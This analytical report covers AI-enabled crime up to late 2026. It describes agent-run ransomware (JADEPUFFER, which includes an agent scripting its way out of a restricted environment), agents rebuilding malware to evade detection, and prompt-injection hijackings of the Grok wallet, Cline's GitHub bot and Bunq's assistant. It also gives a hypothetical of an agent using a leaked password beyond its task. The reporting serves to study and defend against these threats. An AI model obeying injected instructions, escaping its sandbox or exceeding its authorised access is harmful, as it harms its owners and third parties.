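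A third case is an exception to the forum evidence that novices gain little from AI. A seller in Britain advertised working ransomware packages on several criminal forums for $400 to $1,200, and Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written the encryption or evasion features without AI. However, Anthropic reports adverts and not sales, and the seller was joining the existing trade in criminal services rather than replacing it.

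### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Individual cases can't show how common such behaviour is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were a subset of the year's bans, chosen because investigators knew enough about what the users had done. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which gave 13,873 observations.

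| Activity | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences (all methods) | 84.4% |
| Developing tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Moving from one machine to another inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used the model to prepare, and far fewer used it to make decisions inside a network they had broken into, so the 17-organisation case was unusual. Access to an agent does not explain this, because 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code.

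Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Over the same period, use for finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and use for developing tools fell by 12%. The researchers say that better detection may have contributed to the rise in scores. The changes in use are consistent with that rise and depend less on the scoring method, but they are much smaller.

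Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation. This fits Schneier's argument that AI separates the ability to attack from technical skill. But the score measures how worrying an account was, so someone who wrote dangerous malware and never used it could score highly. The sample also leaves out everyone Anthropic didn't catch. If skilled criminals hide better or run their own models, the link between skill and harm could be stronger among criminals in general than in this sample.

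The catalogue covers attacks on computers and includes little about laundering money or managing mules, so the study can't show whether agents help with those steps.

### Crime for profit and espionage in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It presents them as the most notable cases, not as typical misuse. The table sorts the five main cyber operations by aim.

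| Operation | Aim | Scale | Work that agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft collective | Extortion and sale of data | Customers of two software suppliers: about 200 of one, thousands of the other | Explored systems, found valuable data and helped to copy it |
| Russian-speaking extortionist | Ransom or sale of data | 26 gigabytes from one victim; demands of $1.5–2.5 million | Tested web applications for weaknesses without supervision |
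| French-speaking hacktivist | Exposing political opponents | 42 targets, with access to at least 14 | Scouted targets, reviewed code and checked findings |
| Russian espionage group | Intelligence, mainly on Ukraine | More than 20 organisations | Ran phishing and rebuilt malware that security products had caught |
| Chinese-speaking espionage team | Intelligence | About 50 organisations | Looked for unknown flaws and gathered documents |

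The strongest evidence about crime for profit comes from the ShinyHunters affiliates. One went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. One searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords that developers had left in the code. Data thieves did all of this before they had agents, but they needed time to learn how each victim's systems were arranged. Anthropic says the operators often did not understand those systems and left the details to the agent.

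These criminals kept making money in their old ways, by selling data, running a shop for stolen payment cards and demanding ransoms. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit. One affiliate also claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to companies it was extorting.

Espionage is different because the stolen information is itself the product, so there is no money to launder. An agent that speeds up the break-in and the copying speeds up almost the whole operation. When a security product recognised one of the Russian group's malicious programs, agents changed and rebuilt the program until the product no longer detected it, and people stepped in mainly to refine the process. Intelligence services have always rebuilt their tools after detection, but this used to slow them down. Anthropic says that capable attackers could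 now, "at least in theory", do it faster than defenders can respond. If they can, recognising known malware becomes a much weaker defence, which is a serious change under the fourth question. This is not yet evidence that agents have changed how fraud or extortion works.

Anthropic writes that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique, though two involved new flaws of familiar kinds. The hacktivist broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw, and the Chinese-speaking team found unknown flaws in a major security product. The bigger change is that two members of that team were undergraduates, and the hacktivist single-handedly ran a campaign that would once have needed several people.

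Anthropic says AI has lowered criminals' costs but left their potential payoffs "largely unchanged". This makes it worthwhile to attack victims who previously weren't worth the effort, as Herley's formula predicts. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which have extra safeguards, so these cases only show what criminals did with less capable models.

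### JADEPUFFER

On 1 July 2026, the cloud security firm Sysdig reported what it called the first ransomware attack driven from start to finish by a language model. It named the operator JADEPUFFER. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, describes the attack in roughly these phases:

1. **Entry.** The agent got into an internet-facing server through a known flaw in Langflow, an open-source program for building AI applications.
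2. **Search.** It collected passwords and access keys, and tried default passwords on other services it could reach.
3. **Foothold.** It set the server to contact the operator's machine every 30 minutes.
4. **Second server.** It logged in as administrator to a company's production database server, then took over a configuration service through weaknesses that had been public for years.
5. **Encryption.** It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note.
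6. **Destruction.** It deleted whole databases.

In the fourth phase, the agent created an administrator account for itself, but the login failed. Thirty-one seconds later it sent a correction that deleted the account and recreated it properly, and 11 seconds after that the login worked. It recovered from other errors with fixes that were also specific to the fault. Clark also points to more than 600 distinct commands in a short period and to code comments explaining each action, which people rarely write in throwaway code.

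A person could have done all of this with existing tools, and Clark says that no single technique was novel or sophisticated. Automating this kind of crime was not new either, since criminals had long held exposed databases to ransom in bulk. Clark compares the ransom note with those of earlier campaigns. But a fixed script would have stopped at the failed login or carried on without the access it needed. This software was new in that it could finish the job when something unexpected happened.

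The attack failed as extortion. The agent generated an encryption key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The agent's code included a comment that the data had already been backed up to another server, but Clark found no evidence of this. The Bitcoin address is the standard example in Bitcoin's technical documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from training data. But it is also a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins, so the operator may have supplied it. Clark can't tell which happened.

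Losing the key was the opposite of Popp's mistake, which was to leave the key inside the AIDS trojan. In both cases, locking up the data was easier than making a business out of it.

### How much a person directed the attack

In the original post, Clark called the operation "end-to-end" and said that ransomware no longer requires much skill. A few days later, Clark gave CyberScoop, a security news site, an account in which the agent did not carry out every step. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* quotes Clark as saying that a person set up the servers, aimed the operation and "chose a victim". Someone had also obtained the database password in an earlier break-in and supplied it, though Clark had originally described its origin as unknown.

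The two accounts are compatible if "end-to-end" refers only to the technical work. But the supplied password matters because it gave the agent access to the server the operator wanted, and without it the agent would have had to find another way in.

Aaron Walton, an analyst at Expel, another security firm, criticised the coverage. In Scholes (2026), *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, he argued that people were applying the name JADEPUFFER to the agent and forgetting the human operator. He thought the operator looked like an amateur, citing the lost key and the lack of a Bitcoin address, but Sysdig's post does show an address. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* gives a more accurate version of his criticism, that the model may have invented the address. However, Axios also says the agent negotiated with the victim, which Sysdig's post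 does not describe.

Walton's point about responsibility seems right. A person who picks the victim and supplies the password has committed extortion, whatever software carries out the attack. But if the operator was an amateur, that supports part of Sysdig's case. In the same Axios article, Sysdig's Crystal Morin says that someone with no ransomware skills could run the same kind of operation. The evidence suggests such a person could do the damage, but getting paid required at least knowing to check that the key had been saved, and this operator did not check. ZeroFox, a threat intelligence firm, judged that autonomous agents' payloads were likely to produce extortion demands that did not work.

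### The second attack, and a school network

*JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes another JADEPUFFER attack in July, through the same Langflow server and with the same contact address in the ransom note. The operator now had a purpose-built ransomware program that could encrypt about 180 file types, including those that hold AI models. The program corrected the worst mistake of the first attack by using the standard method for protecting a key, so that only the attacker could unlock the files.

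The agent tried and failed to download the program to the server, then wrote a series of scripts to escape its restricted environment and run the ransomware on the underlying machine. It produced a working version in less than six minutes. The program could not steal data, so its only threat was the loss of the files.

Clark attributes the improvement to an operator investing in reusable tools. The operator may have learned, used an AI model to write better ransomware, or bought a finished product. In each case, the first attack's incompetence is a poor guide to later attacks.

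The Langflow server may have been a decoy built to record attackers, so there is some doubt about how much harm either attack did through it. Clark mentions text planted for the agent to read and a file captured "inside the jail", which suggest a decoy. A company that had just suffered a widely reported break-in would also be unlikely to leave the same hole open. Sysdig does not call the server a decoy, though, and it treats the separate database server as a real victim. If the Langflow server was a decoy, the second attack may not have damaged anything that anyone needed.

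In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu describes a September 2026 case in which an affiliate of the established 3AM ransomware group broke into a school in Britain and used ordinary Windows tools to reach other schools. Bitdefender, the security firm that investigated, inferred from the timing that a person and a language model had shared the work. After an error, the next attempt came within 40 to 101 seconds, whether it changed one detail or rewrote the whole command. Moving to a new task took minutes, as if someone was reading the results and deciding what to do.

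Bitdefender could not see the attacker's machine, and could not rule out a person copying text between a chatbot and the network. The delays were longer than in the JADEPUFFER attack, which would fit that explanation. Baciu found nothing novel in the tools. The model seems to have been useful for repetitive configuration, such as linking the schools' separate account systems, where one wrong detail makes the setup fail. This looks like Vibercrime, in which an existing gang with an existing business uses AI for the tedious part of a break-in.

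Axios also reports a case from the security firm Sygnia in which a lone hacker used well-known tactics to complete an attack in 72 hours that would normally have taken weeks.

### What these firms cannot see

An AI company can monitor only its own users, and it can miss some of them. Anthropic found that the hacktivist had worked for a month using only stolen access keys, mixing the traffic with that of the keys' legitimate owners. People who run open models on their own machines leave no record with any company. Walton told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models require more expertise and computing power. If so, companies' records cover much of the misuse for now, but will cover less as open models become easier to run.

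Security firms see the attacks that reach their customers or decoys, and they are most likely to recognise an agent when it leaves obvious signs. JADEPUFFER's code, for example, was full of explanatory comments, which an attacker could remove. If an agent worked quietly and the victim paid and said nothing, the attack would not appear in any of these reports. The known cases therefore probably understate how many attacks use agents and overstate how clumsy such attacks are.

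Other pressures encourage exaggeration. Sysdig sells protection for cloud systems, and Clark's post recommends the kind of monitoring that such firms offer. Brandefense's *Agentic Ransomware* (2026) points out that the claim that an agent ran an attack from end to end comes from a single vendor. Anthropic's incentives are more mixed, because a report of misuse embarrasses the company but also advertises how capable its models are and how closely it watches them. Commercial interest does not always produce alarm, as Expel's response shows.

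The timings and commands in these reports are more reliable than the conclusions the firms draw from them. Nobody disputes that JADEPUFFER corrected a failed login in 31 seconds. But the firms are interpreting their evidence when they claim that "a single operator can achieve the impact of an entire cybercriminal team", or that the skill needed for ransomware has fallen to the cost of running an agent, and neither report documents any payment.

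### Capability and use

Tests show that the best models can do much more than criminals have so far done with them. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. The institute had hardened this one and not deliberately planted a way in. Both OpenAI models took it over without human help in every run they completed, doing original security research along the way. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and as recently as April no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network.

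The test measured what the models could do under favourable conditions. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. A criminal would have to get past the safeguards or wait for a comparable open model. The criminal's agent would also face defenders in a well-run company, who could detect it because, as the NCSC has noticed, current attack agents are noisy. Still, $168 is so little compared with a ransom of even $75,000 that the attack would be profitable even if most attempts failed.

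Criminals may also have little use for such ability yet. JADEPUFFER got in through a flaw that had been on an official US list of exploited weaknesses since May 2025. The 3AM affiliate used tools that come with Windows, and the ShinyHunters affiliates mostly started with stolen passwords and keys. Attackers who can succeed with known methods don't need to invent new ones. The new capability matters more for well-defended organisations, which used to be out of reach for most criminals.

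Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of software flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

The share held steady while the total more than doubled, so the number of exploited flaws rose. If 1.4% of more than 100,000 flaws are exploited, that is at least 1,400, compared with fewer than 700 at the same rate when the total was less than half as large. Attackers appear to have kept pace with the larger supply. If their number or working hours had been the limit, the share should have fallen as the total grew. These figures don't measure how many people suffered, because a flaw counts once whether criminals use it against one company or a million. This year's count is also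 incomplete, because some flaws will turn out later to have been exploited.

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, made many targets vulnerable at once. Security researchers found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models, and the project released fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how news of the flaws leaked early. Many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before website owners could install the fixes, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

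By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The warnings and precautions may have worked, or criminals may have found most of the vulnerable sites not worth robbing. Five days is also a short time to judge by, since extortionists have good reason to copy a company's data quietly before anyone notices the break-in.

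## Crimes that could not exist without AI agents

The criminals who ran agents against companies and schools committed existing offences. New crimes are more likely among attacks on AI systems themselves, such as hijacking an agent, which was impossible before agents existed. But a new target alone doesn't make a crime new, just as car theft is still a form of theft even though it was impossible before cars. The four questions set out earlier, about the act, the organisation, the people involved and the defences, help to distinguish a new crime from an old one with a new target.

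### Hijacking someone else's agent

An agent receives its owner's instructions and the web pages, emails or messages it reads as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts are its owner's instructions. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in something the agent will read, a technique security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

In May 2026 an attacker used this method to empty a cryptocurrency wallet linked to xAI's chatbot, Grok. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says that the attacker posted a message in Morse code on X. Grok and a second agent, Bankrbot, then transferred tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, nobody at xAI administered the wallet, and Grok's X account alone controlled it.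 About 80% of the money later came back.

The closest older offence is fraud. Under England's Fraud Act 2006, a false statement to a machine can count as fraud, so a prosecutor does not have to show that a person was fooled. The prosecutor would still have to argue that the message implied an authority the attacker lacked.

The way the money moved is more unusual, because an agent with its own wallet can make the irreversible payment that bank thieves otherwise need a money mule to make. If many agents had such wallets, thieves could avoid relying on mules, which has limited bank theft for 20 years.

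So far, most hidden instructions aimed at AI systems have nothing to do with theft. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses in an archive of the public web and found such instructions on 285 of 24.8 million sites, or about one in 87,000. Scans of other internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 instructions. About 4,000 were meant to stop AI systems from using a site's content, and another 3,000 were meant to expose visiting bots.

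The researchers also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing hidden instructions. Smaller models reading plain text followed the instructions in up to 8% of trials. When the models could see the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The trials involved nothing to steal, so they measure how often an attack gets through but not what it would earn.

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports a search of the same archive that found mainly pranks, advertising and attempts to keep agents away. Malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but most looked like experiments by individuals. The archive leaves out most social media, so neither search would have found the attack on Grok.

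Later figures suggest faster growth. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports that the security firm Check Point saw detections rise about fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost 1% of the prompts it observed. Automatic detection flags a lot of harmless text, and only half of the keyword matches that Khodayari and colleagues checked were real, but a constant error rate would not produce a fivefold rise in two months.

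### Malicious add-ons

People extend agents with "skills" and other add-ons from public repositories, where criminals can also publish. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that an add-on posing as a source of random facts could make an agent send a user's whole WhatsApp history to a stranger. As SmarterArticles explains, asking users to approve each tool would not have helped, because the add-on changed how the agent used a messaging tool the user had already approved.

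Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the security firm ESET examined 900,000 skills. In the first half of 2026, the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to more than 3,000, and the number it considered suspicious rose from about 10,000 to more than 25,000. The blocked skills were still only about a third of one per cent of those examined.

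Criminals have long hidden malware in free programs and browser extensions, and this is the same offence. ESET argues that agents make it more dangerous because they act with more autonomy when they handle sensitive data or make purchases. The added danger is in the damage each infection can do, which depends on how much access the owner has given the agent.

On 17 February 2026 an attacker published a tampered version of Cline, an AI coding tool, after hijacking an AI bot to obtain Cline's publishing credentials. The attacker had put instructions in the title of a bug report, and the bot followed them. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that the bot had broad permissions and that any user of the code-sharing site GitHub could set it off. The tampered version remained available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026)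 reports about 4,000 downloads, each of which installed a separate agent with full access to the developer's machine.

The REvil gang needed a technical flaw to tamper with Kaseya's software in 2021, whereas Cline's attacker only had to write a sentence.

### Stealing and reselling access to models

Large models are expensive to run, so criminals steal paying customers' access keys and sell access to the models, leaving the customers with the bill. Microsoft sued one such group in December 2024, alleging that it had used stolen keys to resell access to Microsoft's AI services, along with instructions for making harmful images. Sysdig estimated the same year that a thief could run up charges of $46,000 a day on one stolen account.

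Stealing AI access closely resembles telephone toll fraud, in which criminals broke into a company's switchboard and sold international calls at its expense. The remedies are similar, since a company can cap spending, watch for unusual use and cancel a stolen key. Since January 2026, Hughes and colleagues have seen more sellers who take money for access to Claude that they don't have. Stolen access matters mainly because it lets other criminals, such as the hacktivist in Anthropic's 2026 report, use a capable model at someone else's expense and makes them harder to trace.

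### Extortion by destroying AI models

JADEPUFFER's second attack, in July 2026, used ransomware built to encrypt AI models and the data behind them. Clark estimates that rebuilding a model a company has adapted to its own needs costs $75,000 to $500,000 in computing and engineering time. Companies often keep several models on shared storage, where one attack can reach them all. If the training data is stored there too, the company has to reconstruct it before rebuilding the models.

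The documented attack reached one server, possibly a decoy, and no payment is known. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Launches Ransomware Attacks to Destroy AI Models* (2026) says the attack caused "significant financial and operational harm", but the database marks this summary as AI-generated, and Clark identifies no company that lost a model.

Clark also argues that backups help less with models than with ordinary business data, because the latest copy may be weeks or months of training behind. That is true for companies that retrain constantly, but a finished model doesn't change when people use it, so one good copy stays current. A company also has little reason to pay more than the cost of rebuilding. Clark's range matches the ransoms that the criminal in Anthropic's 2025 case demanded from 17 organisations, and holding a model to ransom is ordinary ransomware aimed at a new kind of file.

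### Feeding false sources to chatbots

Chatbots that search the web base their answers on what they find, so people who control enough pages can influence the answers. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation. One forum member said that more than 30% of the sources a chatbot used on one subject were the member's own videos, though this had not yet brought in any visitors. Others recommended posting on Reddit. Hughes and colleagues note that forum members already run many fake accounts there, and that Google's AI services draw on the site.

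Khodayari and colleagues found about 1,500 hidden instructions meant to improve someone's reputation. One site claimed, in the same text on 540 pages, to be the only source on its subject that an AI system should trust.

Most of this is search spam, which is often legal. It becomes fraud if, for example, a chatbot passes on a false phone number for a bank and the person who answers steals the caller's savings. Victims may be easier to mislead than before, because a chatbot may give one confident answer instead of the ten competing links on a search page. Hughes and colleagues expect this to matter more if chatbots replace search engines and the advertising that pays for websites.

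### Impersonation by voice and video

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the company's finance chief and asked for a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with fakes that looked and sounded like the finance chief and other colleagues. The employee sent HK$200 million (about $25 million) to five bank accounts in 15 transfers.

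Fraudsters in Hong Kong impersonated company bosses by video, the same offence criminals have committed by email for many years. Police believed the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public recordings, so they probably didn't need an agent, though they still needed five bank accounts.

This fraud can be called new because the employee was sensibly suspicious and checked in a way that used to work. A convincing imitation once took a talented mimic, but now it takes only recordings, which exist of almost anyone who speaks in public. On the fourth question, one defence has failed, but phoning the finance chief on a number from the company directory would still have exposed the fraud.

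It is hard to know how common such frauds are. In *AI crime*, Maras describes calls in which grandparents believed they heard a grandchild in distress, but qualifies the claim with words such as "purportedly". The trick worked before voice cloning existed, because a frightened person can mistake a stranger's sobbing for a relative's. Apart from the romance scammers who used cloned voices, the forum members whom Hughes and colleagues studied mostly repeated news stories when they discussed deepfake fraud.

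### AI-made sexual images

People have long pasted faces onto other people's bodies, but it took some skill, and the usual targets were celebrities. An image generator can now do it from an ordinary photograph, so anyone may be an offender or a victim. Hughes and colleagues distinguish models that someone must retrain or trick into producing such images from those that produce them for any user on request. They cite Grok's image generator, which people used in early 2026 to make sexualised pictures of real people without consent. They consider this kind of harassment a more urgent problem than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime.

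Faked intimate images of real people are the strongest candidate for a new kind of criminal act. Older laws against sharing private images generally assumed that someone had taken a real picture. Fraud and defamation laws also fit badly, because the images humiliate the victim even when every viewer knows they are fake. Legislatures have therefore written new offences. Britain made it a crime to share such images in 2023 and legislated against making them in 2025, and a 2025 US law covers publishing them.

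Some of this conduct was already illegal. British law has covered computer-made indecent images of children since 1994. In 2025, police from 19 countries took part in Operation Cumberland, which Maras reports led to arrests over an online platform for AI-generated child abuse images. Both offences require an image generator but not an agent.

The table gives a judgement on each of the four questions for all seven candidates.

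| Candidate | Closest older offence | Change in organisation | Offenders or victims | Defences and laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent | Fraud | No mule if the agent can pay | Owners who never see the lie | Staff training is no help; limits on the agent's powers are |
| Malicious add-on | Malware hidden in free software | None | People whose agents have wide access | Repositories can scan and remove |
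| Stolen model access | Telephone toll fraud | None | Companies that pay for AI | Spending caps and cancelled keys |
| Destroyed model | Ransomware | None | Companies that train models | Backups mostly work |
| False sources | Search spam, or fraud if someone loses money | None | People who rely on a single answer | Chatbot companies must judge sources |
| Voice or video fakes | Impersonation fraud | Little; mules still needed | Anyone with public recordings | Video no longer proves identity; calling back works |
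| Sexual images | Doctored photographs | One person can do it alone | Anyone with a photograph | New offences were needed |

### Crimes that nobody chose

In all of these cases, a person meant to do wrong. Maras divides AI crime into crimes against the machine, using the machine, in the machine and by the machine. The first three categories come from Wall. The fourth covers crimes committed by autonomous AI systems, which Maras expects in the future.

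Campedelli describes two ways in which groups of agents might break the law. In the first, people build the agents to commit crimes. One agent might look for susceptible people on social media, another befriend them, a third extract their passwords and a fourth move the money. This is the same idea as the Stand-Alone Complex, and the agents' owner is clearly responsible. In the second, agents with lawful goals produce an unlawful result that nobody planned.

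Campedelli's real examples of the second kind all predate language models. One is pricing software at German petrol stations, which apparently learned to keep prices high. Competition law generally forbids companies from agreeing on prices, so if the software made no agreement, there may be no offence. Another is collusion in online shopping. But in a well-known American prosecution in 2015, a poster seller admitted agreeing with rivals to set their software to match prices, so people had made that agreement.

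A third example is the stock market crash of May 2010, in which trading programs reacted to each other and briefly wiped out about $1 trillion in market value. American prosecutors later blamed part of it on a British trader who had flooded the market with orders he meant to cancel.

The clearest case of a program choosing an illegal act comes from a 2014 art project, in which two Swiss artists gave a simple program a weekly Bitcoin budget to buy random items from a dark web market. Its purchases included ecstasy pills and a copy of a Hungarian passport. Police seized the exhibits, but prosecutors brought no charges and returned everything except the drugs.

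### Who is guilty when an agent chose the act

Serious offences usually require both an act and a guilty state of mind. Someone who starts an agent for a criminal purpose has both, even if the agent picks the victims. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, for example, a hacker can be guilty without having had any particular computer in mind.

The same law covers some unintended damage, because it is an offence to knowingly interfere with a computer without permission while being reckless about harming it. An intruder who wanted only to copy files but used an agent known to delete things could therefore be criminally liable for the deletions.

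The gap in criminal liability appears when the agent's owner had a lawful purpose. Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to find a rival's prices, and the agent finds a leaked password and logs in to the rival's customer records. Unauthorised access is a crime only if the person knows it is unauthorised. A manager who had no idea what the agent would do has probably committed no crime, and the agent can't commit one, because the law does not treat it as a person. The rival could still sue the company. If the manager reads the agent's log and lets it continue, the case against the manager becomes much stronger.

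Campedelli calls this difficulty a "liability gap". Jakubski, by contrast, argues in *Agenci sztucznej inteligencji jako narzędzie współczesnej przestępczości* that agents are tools and that criminal responsibility always rests with people. This is true of every documented attack by criminals, but the manager's case is an exception.

Jakubski's point about proof is likely to matter more often as agents make more decisions themselves, because it becomes harder to connect a person's decision to the harm. A fraudster could claim to have given harmless instructions that the agent misread. If the fraudster used a company's model and the company kept records of the instructions, those records would usually settle the question. But someone who runs an open model at home can delete the records.

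### Waiting for businesses to use agents

Hughes and colleagues suggest that new criminal markets will appear once legitimate businesses depend on agents, but most businesses had not yet managed to use agents for full automation. Up to mid-2026, the only discussion they found on cybercrime forums of successful attacks on companies' AI systems was news stories and some talk of AI-built websites that were easy to break into. The history of cybercrime supports their suggestion, since phishing for bank passwords began only after banking moved online.

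Small thefts from agents need many targets to make much money. The security firm Zscaler found websites with text instructing visiting agents to pay $1 to $5, an amount that an analyst there thought was meant to stay within the agents' spending limits. SC Media reports that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount requested. If 1% of agents with money to spend followed an instruction to pay $3, each visit would earn 3 cents on average, and the site would need a million such visits to make $30,000. Such thefts would not earn much until a great many people let agents pay for things.

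Targeted thefts need only one agent with enough authority. Grok's wallet and Cline's bug-sorting bot were each worth attacking on their own. As banks and software firms adopt agents, they create targets before there is a mass market for agents, and they don't always notice. Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, gave them an AI assistant that could discuss their transactions. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) found in a test that a stranger could send a customer €0.02 with instructions for the assistant in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant would deliver a personalised phishing message inside the bank's app. The bank worked with them to secure the assistant.

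Criminal suppliers may be starting to respond. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents, a month after Hughes and colleagues' forum sample ended.

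## How earlier forecasts compare with recorded losses

It is too early to check whether businesses' use of agents creates new criminal markets, but enough time has passed to check older forecasts. Researchers and government agencies were predicting AI crime before ChatGPT existed, and police forces and companies have since published several years of figures. The comparison is difficult because the forecasts rarely include a measurable outcome, and the figures rarely separate crimes that used AI from the rest.

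### What experts and agencies predicted

For *AI-enabled future crime* (2020), Matthew Caldwell and colleagues at University College London asked academics, police officers, officials and company staff to rank the ways AI might help criminals over the following 15 years. They ranked six as most worrying: faked audio and video of real people, driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, attacks on systems that AI controls, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news.

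Most of that list has held up. The Arup fraudsters used faked video, agents now write tailored phishing messages, and the extortionist who ran Claude Code came close to the blackmail the group had in mind. Driverless cars have not become a common weapon, though the 15-year forecast period runs until 2035. The list ranked worries without estimating how much crime AI would cause, so it can't be checked on that point. Dupont and colleagues think researchers can now move beyond such rankings because they can observe criminals adopting AI as it happens.

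Britain's NCSC has made the most checkable forecasts. In its 2023 review, it judged that AI was more likely in the short term to amplify existing threats than to create wholly new ones, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *NCSC 2023 annual review* (2024). So far, this forecast has been right about break-ins, where the documented attacks used familiar techniques.

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, published in January 2024, forecast that AI would "almost certainly increase the volume and heighten the impact" of cyber attacks over two years. On the probability scale that British intelligence analysts use, "almost certain" means at least 95%. Attacks had increased by the end of that period in January 2026, but they had also been increasing for years before the forecast, so a forecast of more attacks would probably have come true without AI. Testing whether AI contributed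 to the increase would require knowing how many attacks there would have been without it.

*Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI, NCSC warns* (Jacques, 2024) reports that the NCSC also expected AI to lower the barrier for novices, hackers-for-hire and hacktivists. This happened late and unevenly. At the end of 2025, novices on open forums were still getting little help from chatbots, although Anthropic had by then found a ransomware seller who apparently could not have written the ransomware without AI.

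The NCSC (2024) later wrote that AI was "transforming the cyber threat". It explained that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of their attacks, which is mostly a speed-up by the four questions.

In May 2025 the NCSC made a testable forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would stay involved. "Unlikely" on the same scale means a chance of 25% to 35%. With less than a month to go, no documented crime has contradicted the forecast. JADEPUFFER needed a person's help, and none of its techniques was advanced. Dupont and colleagues also describe a 2025 case in which Chinese state hackers used agents at several stages of an attack but were less effective because the model made things up. However, two OpenAI models have now taken over a hardened test network without help, so the forecast still holds only because no criminals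 have been seen using models this way.

Europol, the European Union's police agency, warned in March 2025 that autonomous AI could lead to criminal networks run entirely by AI, which would transform cybercrime. But Europol gave no date or probability, so the warning can't be proved wrong. The NCSC's 2026 review is more useful because it gives separate probabilities for new goals and for faster attacks, but it is too recent to check.

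### The claim that 80% of ransomware attacks used AI

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues) gave a figure for AI's role in ransomware in its subtitle, "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". MIT's Sloan School of Management published the working paper in April 2025. Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, a security vendor.

The trade press repeated the 80.83% figure. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) reported in September that AI had powered that share of about 2,800 incidents from 2023 and 2024, and that criminals were using agents to run whole campaigns, from reconnaissance to extortion. Sysdig did not report its first case of an agent running a whole campaign until July 2026.

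Security researchers criticized the paper later that year. Kevin Beaumont, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, wrote that the firms that clean up after attacks keep finding the same ways in, chiefly stolen passwords and unpatched devices. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* says the paper's criteria for deciding that an attack involved AI were unclear, and that some of the malware it cited had been inactive for years. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

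According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, the paper said that 80.83% of recorded events "were attributed to" attackers who used AI. The wording suggests that the paper may have counted every attack by a gang that had used AI, whether or not AI played a part in that attack. If ten gangs each carried out 280 attacks and eight of them had used AI at least once, perhaps to translate a ransom note, this method would give 80% even if AI played a part in only 20 attacks.

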